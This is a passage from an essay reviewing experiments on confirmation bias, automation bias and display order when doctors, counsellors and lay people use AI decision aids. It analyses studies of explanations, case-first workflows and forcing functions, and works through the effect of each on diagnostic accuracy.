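The experts had a ten-second timer for half the images. Rosbach and colleagues expected this to strengthen confirmation bias, but the slope fell from 0.65 to 0.56. They suggest that automation bias may have become dominant, because the index of reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55. A simpler explanation is that hurried experts moved further towards all advice, which has to lower the slope because the slope is 1 − k in the formula. The two results may be the same change measured twice, in which case they do not show whether time pressure made experts more or less inclined to favour advice that agreed with them.

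### How closely people check an AI that agrees

Confirmation bias should also affect how carefully people examine the AI's output. Spillner and colleagues found that participants took about 54% as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their initial choice. This resembles Edwards and Smith's finding that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs.

The difference is not all due to how carefully people read explanations, because the same pattern appeared in the group without explanations. People probably also took time to decide whether to switch answers, which they rarely have to consider when the AI agrees with them. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, on a question where the AI had agreed with every participant's first choice. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction.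 This shows that people often skip an explanation when the AI agrees with them, but the researchers did not run a matching test for when it disagrees.

A doctor who skips an AI's explanation because its diagnosis matches hers saves time if both are right, but if both are wrong, she may miss a sign of the error, such as the model's having based "pneumonia" mainly on the patient's age.

### When the reasons match what the user believes

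An explanation can also agree or disagree with a user's beliefs about causes. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, studied this at six job centres in a European country between October 2019 and June 2020. A program rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. The counsellor then kept or changed the rating and stated her confidence from 1 to 5. Counsellors at three of the centres saw only the rating, while those at the other three also saw a feature attribution listing six factors. For a high rating, these were the six factors that most raised the estimated risk, so the display was as one-sided as in the parity argument.

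The researchers inferred counsellors' beliefs from the seven factors that best predicted their final ratings, such as age and receiving a certain welfare payment. They did not ask counsellors directly. They compared cases in which at least four of the program's six main factors were on this list with cases in which none were. The table shows the average confidence implied by their statistical model.

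| What counsellors saw | None of the program's factors matched | Four or more matched |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Rating and factors | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Wan and colleagues describe the result as confirmation bias because showing the factors raised confidence in matching cases by 0.28 points relative to the others. But showing the factors reduced confidence by 0.25 points when none matched, and raised it by only about 0.03 when four or more did. The main effect therefore seems to be that counsellors lost confidence when the program's reasons were unfamiliar. That could be a bias against unwelcome evidence or a reasonable response to a program that seems to be using the wrong information.

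The effect is also less certain than the reported significance levels imply. The researchers assigned whole centres to each condition but tested the results as if they had assigned individual cases. Six centres can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a test based on the actual assignment could never give a p-value below 0.05.

Another difficulty is that the seven factors may partly reflect the program's judgement, because counsellors saw its rating before giving their own. A later analysis of the same experiment, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), lists nine factors that best predicted the program's ratings, including five of the seven.

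In the later analysis, the researchers avoided this problem by looking for a factor on which counsellors and the program disagreed. The program tended to rate graduates as higher risks, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' risk ratings. The researchers also waited to find out who stayed unemployed, so they could measure accuracy as well as confidence.

For 5,728 people whom the program had rated as high risks, showing counsellors the six factors made their final assessments less accurate. The loss was about 10 percentage points larger when a college education was one of the six. Most of this extra loss came from cases in which counsellors changed the program's rating. Wan and colleagues suggest that the surprising claim about education distracted counsellors from other relevant factors.

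This is among the better evidence that an ordinary classifier can trigger confirmation bias. Automation bias fits the result poorly, because it would have led counsellors to accept the high rating, and they did worse mainly when they rejected it. Anchoring on their own view of graduates is not a full explanation either, since counsellors who saw only the rating presumably held the same view. The extra harm seems to have come from seeing a reason they disagreed with. However, the evidence depends on a comparison of three centres with three others, and the researchers did not record what counsellors paid attention to. They also note that in other circumstances a counsellor's belief might be more accurate than the program's reason, and seeing the conflict could then improve her decision.

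If the interpretation is right, counsellors rejected good advice because they favoured their own hypothesis, which is the opposite of fixating on the program's label. A hypothesis-based explanation could also lead users to reject good advice if it included a reason they found implausible.

### When the hypothesis comes from the machine

The parity argument mainly concerns users who adopt the program's hypothesis and then look for support. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington study of 528 people who screened job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations were racially biased, people's choices tended to be biased the same way. Participants may have deferred to the machine, or they may have read the favoured applicants' CVs more generously because of its recommendation. Only the second would be confirmation bias,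 and their choices alone don't show which they did.

A more informative approach is to measure how an AI's output changes the weight people give each piece of evidence. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) asked 607 people to decide whether to invest money with borrowers who might keep all of it. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They first judged 10 borrowers without help, then 20 others with an AI's predictions, and then the original 10 again without help. Some saw only the predictions, while others also saw a feature attribution for each one. The researchers used participants' decisions to infer how much weight they gave each trait.

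People who saw only a prediction gave the ten traits 64% less weight on average, though the reduction was statistically clear for only three of them. People who also saw attributions gave more weight to the traits that were important to the AI's predictions and less to agreeableness, which they had relied on most at the start but which hardly affected those predictions. They also gave the prediction about 27% less weight than people who saw only the prediction.

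Relying less on the traits was sensible in this task, because the AI had already used all ten and participants knew it. The intensive-care aid, however, used only vital signs, so a doctor who gave less weight to the whole chart because of its prediction would lose information that the program never had. A bare label could therefore cause her to overlook other diagnoses by making her rely less on the evidence, even if she didn't search selectively for support. This would be closer to automation bias or premature closure than to confirmation bias.

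The effects of seeing attributions also lasted longer. When participants judged the original borrowers again, those who had seen only predictions weighted the traits much as before, while those who had seen attributions had changed some of their weights. Bauer and colleagues, who also studied 153 property experts estimating the prices of German flats, report that these lasting changes showed confirmation bias, which allowed misconceptions to persist and even accumulate. In medicine, a similar effect could carry over to patients the doctor diagnoses without an aid.

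Spillner's participants often kept their own answers when the AI disagreed with them. They switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they both rejected good advice and followed bad advice. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have achieved by always accepting the AI's answer.

Ordinary classifiers can reinforce a user's mistake, provoke her into rejecting good advice, and reduce the weight she gives to the evidence. The experiments provide much less support for the claim that a label makes users look for evidence that fits it. Spillner's study measured how long people took, and the first of Bauer's studies inferred how they weighted the traits, but neither recorded which evidence people chose to look at after the AI named an answer.

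### A head-to-head test

None of these experiments compares a hypothesis-based explanation with an ordinary classifier and counts the alternatives that users neglect. Le and colleagues came close by comparing a recommendation with evidence about every price class, but their task had no unlisted answer for people to overlook.

A better experiment would vary the number of hypotheses separately from their presentation, because the parity argument concerns the number and the main reply to it concerns the presentation. Doctors could use one of four displays:

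| | Numerical scores for each finding | The same evidence in clinical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | An ordinary classifier with a feature attribution | A written case for and against the label |
| Three diagnoses | Scores for and against each diagnosis | A written case for and against each diagnosis |

A fifth group would see only a label, and a sixth would have no AI. All the displays would come from the same model and agree on the most likely diagnosis. Doctors would open the items in each patient's chart one at a time, so the software could record what they looked at. At the end they would list every diagnosis they still considered possible, with a probability for each.

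The most important cases would be those in which none of the three diagnoses was correct. If one were correct, doctors who saw all three could do better just because their list included the answer. The parity argument predicts that doctors who see one diagnosis will miss the correct answer more often than those who see three. If a persuasive story causes the bias, doctors who read clinical sentences will miss it more often than those who see scores. If doctors with no AI miss it just as often as everyone else, neither format is causing the misses.

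To identify the bias, researchers could add the two tests described earlier. They could credit the advice to a colleague to detect automation bias, and show a contradictory finding to distinguish premature closure from confirmation bias. They could also make some doctors open every item in the chart. If those doctors still missed the diagnosis more often with one display than another, selective search could not fully explain the difference, leaving biased weighing or anchoring as the remaining explanations.

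Asking for a provisional judgement would show whose hypothesis a doctor was pursuing, but it could also change the result. Spillner and colleagues cite a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which people who decided before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it. In Spillner and colleagues' own data, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to abandon it. Asking only half the doctors for a provisional judgement would show how much asking changes the result.

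The AI should be right about as often as a real aid. If it were wrong half the time, as in Pafla's experiment, doctors would do well simply by distrusting it. But with a realistic error rate, the most important cases, those where the correct diagnosis is missing from the AI's list, would be rare, so the experiment would have to be large. Suppose doctors name the missing diagnosis in 40% of such cases with one display and 50% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 385 judgements of such cases in each group. If every doctor judged 20 patients, two of whom had a diagnosis missing from the list, six groups would require more than 1,100 doctors. An initial experiment could compare only the ordinary classifier with the written case for three diagnoses. This would require about 385 doctors in total, or somewhat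 more if each doctor tended to do equally well on both of these patients.

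## What forward reasoning is and why it might help

Forward reasoning means working from the findings to a hypothesis. For example, a doctor reasons forward if she concludes from a patient's sharp pain and clear X-ray that he probably has an embolism. Backward reasoning means starting from a hypothesis and looking for findings that match it, as when a doctor suspects pneumonia and asks about fever. An AI that shows a single diagnosis or a list of them gives the doctor a hypothesis to start from. If starting from a hypothesis causes confirmation bias, designers could hide the AI's output until the doctor has examined the findings herself.

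### Where the idea came from

In *Knowledge Based Solution Strategies in Medical Reasoning* (1986), Patel and Groen studied how seven cardiologists explained a written case of endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. In their explanations, the cardiologists who diagnosed it correctly reasoned only forward, from facts in the text through causal rules to the diagnosis. Those who misdiagnosed it mixed forward and backward reasoning. They tended to start with a broad hypothesis and work back to the facts, or to bring in irrelevant rules.

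Patel and her colleagues also described how experts and novices reason differently. In Wang and colleagues' summary, experts start from observations such as vital signs and test results, while novices start from possible diagnoses and look for matching findings. Novices then make mistakes, partly because they know too little and partly because of confirmation bias.

The 1986 evidence concerns how doctors explain a diagnosis, which may differ from how they reached it. Groen and Jerney, in *From Children's Arithmetic to Medical Problem Solving*, also describe the finding as one about "diagnostic explanations". A cardiologist who guessed endocarditis from the first few lines and then checked her guess could still give an explanation that runs neatly from the facts to the diagnosis. Mixing forward and backward reasoning may also be a result of a wrong diagnosis rather than its cause, because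 a doctor with the wrong answer has to work backwards to account for the facts that don't fit.

Norman (2013), however, reviews research at Michigan State and McMaster universities in which clinicians and students saw people trained to play patients, then described their thinking aloud or while watching a video of the session. At every level of experience, they worked in much the same way, forming several hypotheses within a few minutes and then gathering information to test them. Monteiro (2013), in *Diagnostic Reasoning*, adds that the experts' advantage was better hypotheses, and that the link between forward reasoning and expertise may be a product of the experimental situation.

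### From expert doctors to AI displays

Designers usually show an AI's conclusion and its certainty first and let users open the details if they want, mainly to avoid overloading users with information. Wang and colleagues recommend the reverse order, with the findings shown first.

Most of the 14 clinicians in Wang and colleagues' sessions wanted to form their own differentials first. Once they had a first hypothesis, they wanted to know what the AI had concluded so that they could consider alternatives. If it gave a disease a higher risk than they expected, they looked for vital signs that might explain the difference. They then usually returned to the original data to check any new idea. The researchers describe this as repeated movement between forward and backward reasoning.

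Sessions like these help researchers learn what users want and where a design confuses them, but they can't show how common a behaviour is among doctors or whether the order of the display changes diagnoses. The clinicians were 24 to 29 years old and came from one hospital department, and each session lasted about half an hour. The researchers sometimes prompted the clinicians to try particular explanations, which may account for some of the movement back and forth.

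The clinicians looked first because they did not yet trust the AI's accuracy and knew that relying on it could bias them. Neither reason requires an expert's habit of forward reasoning, and these doctors were fairly junior, with an average of 2.9 years' experience. If distrust was the main reason, clinicians may stop looking first as they get used to an accurate aid, and a design that merely allows them to look first may then stop working. The one clinician who started with the predictions did so after the AI had been right about his first patient, and he then got the diagnosis wrong.

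### Three procedures with one name

"Showing the findings first" can mean several things:

| Procedure | What the user sees first | What she must do before the AI's answer appears |
|---|---|---|
| Looking only | The raw case | Nothing, so she may barely glance at it |
| Recording a provisional judgement | The raw case | Write down her own answer |
| Attributions first | The findings, with scores for how much each one influenced the AI's output | Nothing |

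Having the user only look requires the least effort from her, but nobody can tell how carefully she looked or whether she formed an opinion. Having her write down an answer makes her form one, but it may also commit her to that answer, as dissonance theory predicts.

A provisional judgement has a separate advantage, which is that it keeps the doctor's opinion independent of the AI's. In the earlier example of a doctor who is right in 70% of cases and an AI that is right in 80%, the AI is wrong and the doctor right in 14% of cases, and their disagreement is a warning. Now suppose that she sees the AI's answer first and simply adopts it half the time. She will disagree with it in only 7% of cases where it is wrong, so half of these warnings disappear. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. The chance that the AI is right when they agree falls from 90% to:

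(0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.56) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.62) = 84%

This argument holds even if the doctor adopts the AI's answer because of automation bias, anchoring or politeness rather than confirmation bias. It does require that she take the disagreement seriously once she sees it.

### How attributions give the answer away

Wang and colleagues recommend, among other things, showing feature attributions before the predicted diagnosis. But the program has to calculate attributions for a specific output, so the scores can reveal that output to the user.

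The table extends the earlier calculation for pulmonary embolism to every condition in the invented case, with the attributions in percentage points.

| Output explained | Sharp pain | Clear X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | +11 | −37 |
| Heart failure | −21 | −7 |
| Pulmonary embolism | +14 | +40 |
| Other | −4 | +4 |

The aid might hide its diagnosis but still mark the pain +14 and the clear X-ray +40. Embolism is the only condition that both findings make more probable. A doctor who knows that a clear X-ray is unusual in pneumonia can infer the hidden diagnosis, perhaps without trying. She then has the AI's hypothesis before she has examined the case, which the procedure was supposed to prevent.

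Something similar could happen with the intensive-care aid. On one of its screens, low oxygen saturation and low blood pressure pushed the prediction towards shock. A clinician who saw those two vital signs singled out could probably infer shock without seeing the label. Wang and colleagues also noticed that large attributions drew clinicians to particular vital signs, which they used to generate further hypotheses. This is useful when a doctor wants new ideas, but it means attributions influence her ideas even without a label.

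At first, most of the clinicians avoided both the predictions and the attributions. One said he wanted to form his own differential diagnoses first, but he was willing to start with the vital signs and their attributions, so he may have seen a hint of the AI's answer while trying to avoid it.

Designers could make the hint less obvious by showing only the size of each score. Embolism would then give 14 and 40 and pneumonia 11 and 37, so the doctor could not easily tell the two apart, although the display would still direct her to the X-ray. Showing the scores for all four conditions would avoid singling one out, but it would name the candidates and so become a hypothesis-based explanation. A safer option is to mark any measurement outside a normal range that does not depend on the predicted diagnosis. These marks would not be attributions, and they would look the same whatever the AI had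 concluded.

### The argument for looking first

Leaving attributions aside, the argument for examining the raw case first has three premises:

1. A hypothesis suggested in advance changes which findings people notice and how they interpret them.
2. People who examine the case before seeing a suggestion avoid this influence.
3. Forward reasoning is a better way to diagnose, which is why experts use it.

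The case-first thesis depends on only the first two. Looking at the case before the AI's output appears could keep out the AI's influence even if forward reasoning had no other advantage.

### What people see after a suggestion

*The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features* (LeBlanc, 2000) tested the first premise with 20 second-year medical students and 20 family medicine residents. They looked at eight head-and-shoulders photographs of patients, chosen as classic examples of a disease, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was correct for half of the photographs. For the other half, it was a plausible wrong diagnosis with a matching history. Participants looked for signs that could have led to the suggestion, then listed every clinically important sign they saw.

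Two experienced specialists had identified the signs present in the picture. They had also listed signs of the wrong diagnosis that someone might mistakenly see there, labeled "false signs" in the table.

| Participants and suggestion | Real signs reported | False signs reported | Correct diagnosis rated most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, correct suggestion | 49% | 6% | 80% |
| Students, wrong suggestion | 35% | 27% | 7% |
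| Residents, correct suggestion | 53% | 8% | 81% |
| Residents, wrong suggestion | 40% | 24% | 13% |

One photograph showed a man with stomach cancer and a tan. Students who had read "liver cancer" were more likely to report jaundice, although the whites of his eyes were not yellow. They were also more likely to miss a swollen lymph node above his collarbone. Another photograph showed a boy whose glands were swollen from mumps. Some participants mistook the swelling for the round face typical of Cushing's disease, a hormone disorder.

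These results show biased interpretation directly, which few of the experiments with AI did. However, LeBlanc's instructions told participants to look for signs that fitted the suggested diagnosis, so the results may exaggerate the effect of a label that a doctor merely sees. The misleading histories also contributed to the results, and a second experiment separated the two influences. When students read a history that fitted the true disease but saw a wrong diagnosis, they reported 25% of the false signs, compared with 13% when the diagnosis was also correct. The wrong diagnosis reduced the share who favoured the correct one from 69% to 24%. This setup is closer to an AI misdiagnosing a patient whose chart is accurate.

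Suggesting an answer can also bias people when the images are clear. In *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli*, Hannah and Brooks (2006) taught people to recognise four imaginary species from clear line drawings of their legs, tails and bodies. Before classifying each new animal, participants rated how likely it was to belong to a species that the experimenter named. Among the 42 people who said they classified the animals by their typical features, about 28% of animals were put in a plausible wrong species when the experimenter had named that species, compared with about 18% when the experimenter had named the correct one. The effect was larger when the feature that suggested the wrong species looked exactly as it had on animals of that species during training.

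Reminding people of rival hypotheses does not reliably solve the problem. LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues gave students a suggested diagnosis for each of several electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). Some students knew that the answer was one of three named diagnoses, while others had to consider all ten they had learned. The suggestion influenced which features students reported just as much in both groups. LeBlanc points out in the thesis that the three included the diagnoses most easily confused with each other, which students with the longer list were probably already considering. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that adding two rivals to an AI's display would cancel the effect of its leading hypothesis.

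### What a suggestion helps people notice

A correct suggestion also helped LeBlanc's participants see real signs. Hiding the AI's output has a cost if doctors would otherwise miss such signs.

People do miss obvious features. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance* (Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman, 2000), both students and experts became about 20% more accurate when the researchers described the key features of photographs in words, even though the features were plainly visible. In a second experiment, which LeBlanc summarises, students who considered the correct diagnosis reported 20% more of the visible signs than students who tried to avoid thinking of any diagnosis. Students who considered five diagnoses, including the correct one, came in between.

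Whether a suggestion helps on average depends on how often it is right. Suppose that LeBlanc's students would have reached the correct diagnosis half the time without a suggestion, a figure the experiment did not measure. In the condition with accurate histories, they favoured it in 69% of cases after a correct suggestion and 24% after a wrong one. If the suggestions are right with probability a, the average improves when:

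0.69a + 0.24(1 − a) > 0.50

This requires a to be above about 58%. An aid that is right 80% of the time would therefore help these students overall, but make their diagnoses much worse when it was wrong. Permanently withholding its output would reduce the errors it causes, but also lose the larger number of correct diagnoses it prompts. The case-first order is a compromise because the doctor eventually sees the suggestion.

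Brooks and colleagues' study also suggests a way to keep some of the benefit of a hypothesis without giving one. When asked about specific features, students who had avoided any diagnosis were as likely to say that a visible feature was present as those who had considered the correct diagnosis. The diagnosis seems to have helped students know where to look. An aid could do the same without revealing the AI's answer by asking the doctor to check the same list of features in every breathless patient, including fever, swollen ankles and a swelling in one leg.

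### Hypotheses that doctors bring themselves

The second premise is that people who examine the evidence first avoid the influence of a suggestion. They do avoid the AI's influence, but they soon have a hypothesis anyway. The clinicians in Norman's review had several within minutes, and some doctors will have one as soon as they read the referral letter.

Their own hypotheses can then bias what they see. *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer, 2014) describes a tendency to interpret incoming information as support for whichever judgement is emerging, and reports that researchers have measured it in doctors. In the invented case, a doctor who has only heard about the pain may already favour pneumonia when she opens the X-ray, so she may see a faint haze even though nobody has suggested pneumonia to her.

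Another of LeBlanc's experiments shows why the first interpretation matters. Students received a wrong diagnosis first and then the correct one. About 35% of their final answers favoured the correct diagnosis, compared with 7% in the first experiment, where it was never suggested. The share of false signs they reported changed much less, from 27% to 21%, so they could change their minds about the diagnosis without looking again at the evidence.

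This result is evidence both for and against looking first. An accurate first look, taken before the AI's output appears, could protect a doctor from a wrong suggestion. When LeBlanc's students received the correct diagnosis first and a wrong one second, 78% of their answers still favoured the correct one. But if the doctor misreads a finding, a correct AI diagnosis that comes afterwards may not change how she sees it. The benefit of looking first therefore depends on how often her first reading is right, which depends on her knowledge.

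A suggested diagnosis can sway even experienced doctors. Hatala, Norman and Brooks, in *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation*, gave ten electrocardiograms to 30 final-year medical students, 15 residents and 15 cardiologists. According to LeBlanc's account, all three groups were most accurate when the patient's history suggested the correct diagnosis, less accurate with no history, and least accurate with a misleading one. The misleading histories also led them to report more features of the wrong diagnosis. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, found that patients' histories affected how both expert and novice radiologists rated the features on difficult chest films.

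LeBlanc sees the similarity between students and residents as a challenge to the claim that doctors shift to forward reasoning as they gain experience, but concedes that residents with 6 to 18 months of training may still be close to novices. The results from cardiologists partly answer that objection, but they don't refute Patel and Groen, since an expert might reason forward without prompting and backward after reading a suggestive history. If so, experts have as much reason as students to look at the case before an AI names a diagnosis.

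### Teaching beginners to reason forward

According to the third premise, forward reasoning is part of what makes experts accurate, but it could equally be a result of what they know. A cardiologist who has learned that an embolism often leaves the X-ray clear can go straight from a clear X-ray and sharp pain to a likely diagnosis. A student who hasn't learned this guesses a disease and checks whether it fits. Telling her to start from the findings doesn't give her the knowledge she lacks.

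In *The Benefit of Diagnostic Hypotheses in Clinical Reasoning*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1999) tested this by teaching psychology undergraduates to diagnose electrocardiograms. One group first listed all the features and then used rules to combine them into a diagnosis. The other group tried to work out the diagnosis first and then looked for features that supported it.

| Experiment | Correct diagnoses, forward reasoning | Correct diagnoses, backward reasoning |
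|---|---|---|
| Forward group lost sight of the tracing after listing features | 41.9% | 61.3% |
| Forward group kept the tracing | 49.4% | 61.9% |

The first comparison was unfair to the forward group because they could not go back to check anything. But they still did worse by 12.5 percentage points when they kept the tracing. LeBlanc reports that students who listed features first included irrelevant ones, which they had to explain when they chose a diagnosis. A hypothesis seems to have helped the others decide which features mattered.

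The experiment is strong evidence against telling beginners to put off forming a hypothesis, but much weaker evidence against hiding an AI's output, because nobody suggested a diagnosis to the students in the backward group. They came up with one themselves by looking at the tracing, so in the terms used for AI aids, both groups examined the case first. A doctor can therefore examine the case first and still reason backward from her own hypothesis, and this experiment suggests that a beginner should.

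Monteiro doubts that the distinction between forward and backward reasoning is useful for teaching or for reducing errors. The results with electrocardiograms support that view for teaching. AI displays are different because a designer can control when the AI's answer appears, even if nobody can control the order of a doctor's thoughts.

### Using both directions

Eva, Hatala, LeBlanc and Brooks reported in 2007 that combined reasoning strategies help novice diagnosticians overcome misleading information. Combining the directions makes sense because a doctor who only lists findings may not recognise which ones matter, and one who only tests a hypothesis may overlook findings it does not predict. If a doctor suspects pneumonia, checks for fever and cough, and then goes through the remaining findings without asking whether they fit, she has a better chance of noticing the swollen leg. The clinicians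 in Wang and colleagues' sessions moved between the directions without being taught to.

*ASCODI* (Battefeld, Liedeker et al., 2024) describes an early version of an aid designed to support forward reasoning by neurologists whose patients have briefly lost consciousness. The neurologist asks for information in any order, and each possible diagnosis stays inactive until she proposes it. She then links findings to her hypotheses by dragging them across the screen. She should also be able to ask which symptoms her hypotheses fail to explain, which would direct her attention back to those findings.

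The designers also want the system to detect signs of bias and suggest further information or another hypothesis, but they had not finished this part. These suggestions would be hard to time. If one appears when the neurologist has barely started, she loses the benefit of looking first. If it appears after she has settled on a diagnosis, she may already have interpreted the ambiguous findings in her own way, and LeBlanc's students rarely revised such interpretations even after reading the correct diagnosis.

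## Experiments on examining the case before seeing the AI's output

Researchers have tested the case-first order by showing some people an AI's output from the start and others only after they had looked at the case themselves. In experiments with an ordinary classifier, people who looked first followed less of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. In the largest trial with lists of diagnoses, the doctors who saw the list early did best.

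### Radiologists who read the X-ray first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders among 19 radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. An AI gave every finding a confidence score, and a red triangle flagged those that scored 60% or more.

In the one-step workflow, 11 radiologists saw the scores and flags alongside the X-ray. In the two-step workflow, the other 8 recorded provisional judgements before revealing the AI's output, and could then change their answers. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

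| | One-step (AI first) | Two-step (case first) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist reported | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Would ask a colleague about a finding they reported but the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Images for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

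*Only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

The radiologists who saw the AI's output first agreed with it more, whether it was right or wrong. But the study had so few participants that most of these differences are uncertain. The researchers used one-sided tests for agreement with the AI and accepted p-values up to 0.10, rather than the usual 0.05. The p-value was 0.07 for the difference in flagged findings and 0.11 for the difference in usefulness, which is above even the 0.10 threshold.

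Findings that scored just above or just below 60% give better evidence that the flags influenced people. The AI rated these almost equally likely to be present, but only those above 60% had a red triangle. In the researchers' statistical model, crossing that threshold raised the chance that a radiologist reported a finding by 24 percentage points in the one-step group and 11 points in the two-step group. The 11 points can't be due mainly to the flags, because the two-step radiologists had judged the images before seeing any and rarely changed their answers. Findings just above the threshold were probably somewhat easier to see. The extra 13 points in the one-step group are therefore a better estimate of the flags' influence than the full 24.

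A later breakdown suggests that the flags mattered mostly for less serious findings. Radiologists in the one-step group reported 76% of the flagged findings that needed no urgent care, compared with 65% in the two-step group. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

### Warnings that the radiologists ignored

The radiologists who made provisional judgements before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of 10,560 after seeing it. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own judgement about 95% of the time, so the AI had almost no effect on their decisions.

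They would often have done better to switch to the AI's answer. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was about 4 points more accurate overall, at 94% to their 90%. This implies that the AI was right and they were wrong on about 7.5% of findings, and the reverse on about 3.5%. The AI was therefore right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, at least by the panel's standard.

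A disagreement with the AI is a useful warning only if the doctor acts on it, and these radiologists seldom did. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would consult a colleague 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the one-step group. The rates varied greatly among radiologists, and some never asked for a second opinion.

Deciding first did not take longer; both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Even so, the two-step radiologists rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 from the one-step group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening a task they have just finished.

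According to their review, earlier experiments with lay people found little effect of order. In 2019, Green and Chen reported slightly better predictions when people decided first. In a 2021 experiment, Fogliato and two colleagues detected no difference. Spillner and colleagues also had 150 people use a one-step version of their student drop-out task, but left them out of the published analysis.

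The radiologists' form listed all 33 findings, so no radiologist could miss a finding because it was unlisted. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about anchoring and over-reliance than about fixation.

### Making people think before they see the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and suggested replacing a different one in the rest.

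In the simple designs, the AI's suggestion and its reasons appeared at once. The forcing designs worked as follows:

- **Update:** the participant answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change her answer.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On demand:** the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.

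Each person used two designs from the study, one after the other. The table gives the results for choosing the high-carbohydrate ingredient. The last row is approximate, calculated from the first two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
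| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but on meals the AI got wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs also seem to have lowered accuracy somewhat when the AI was right, which left overall accuracy almost unchanged. On the complete task, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

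This experiment provides mixed evidence that users dislike forcing functions, although people often cite it as showing that they do. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in the AI at 3.72 with the forcing designs and 3.91 with the simple ones, and their wish to use the system often at 3.62 and 3.78, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). The people who liked and trusted the AI more also did worse when it was wrong, so a designer who picks the most popular interface could pick the one that misleads people most.

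The benefit may also depend on how much a person enjoys mental effort. With forcing, the share of completely correct answers on meals the AI got wrong rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed mental effort more, and from 3% to 6% among the others. The smaller increase could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on identifying the ingredient alone.

### How less over-reliance can mean more errors

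Under the same assumptions as before, the doctor who is right in 70% of cases and the AI that is right in 80% would agree on the correct diagnosis for 112 of 200 patients and on a wrong one for 12. They would disagree on the other 76, and the AI would be correct for 48 of those and the doctor for 28.

Suppose that when the doctor sees the AI's answer from the start, she adopts it for half of the patients on whom they would disagree, but for only a quarter when she records her own answer first.

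| Errors among 200 patients | AI first | Case first |
|---|---|---|
| She followed wrong advice | 14 | 7 |
| She ignored right advice | 24 | 36 |
| She and the AI were both wrong | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 55 |

An experiment that measured only over-reliance would report that the case-first order had halved it. Yet the doctor would misdiagnose five more patients.

To reduce her errors, the case-first order has to make her more selective. If w is the fall in the share of wrong advice she follows, and r is the fall in the share of right advice she follows, the order helps when:

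28w > 48r, or w > 1.7r

For example, if looking first cut her use of wrong advice from 50% to 25% but her use of right advice only from 50% to 40%, she would avoid 7 errors and make about 5 new ones. The threshold depends on how skilled the doctor and the AI are. For an AI that is right with probability a and a doctor who is right with probability d:

w ÷ r > a(1 − d) ÷ [d(1 − a)]

A doctor who is right 90% of the time and uses the same AI has a threshold of 0.44. She would benefit from examining the case first even if doing so made her reject right and wrong advice equally often, because her own answer is usually better.

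The meal experiment came out close to even. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals the AI got wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, which adds up to a gain of roughly 1 point. Among the radiologists, the case-first order gained 4 points when the AI was wrong and lost 2 when it was right. If the AI was right on 94% of those findings, as it was overall, the net effect was a loss:

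0.06 × 4 − 0.94 × 2 = −1.6 percentage points

That estimate is rough because each of its inputs has a margin of error of several points. It also counts all errors as equally serious. A hospital might accept a few more errors overall if examining the case first prevented the most dangerous ones, such as sending home a patient with an embolism because an AI suggested a pulled muscle.

### General practitioners who saw a list early or late

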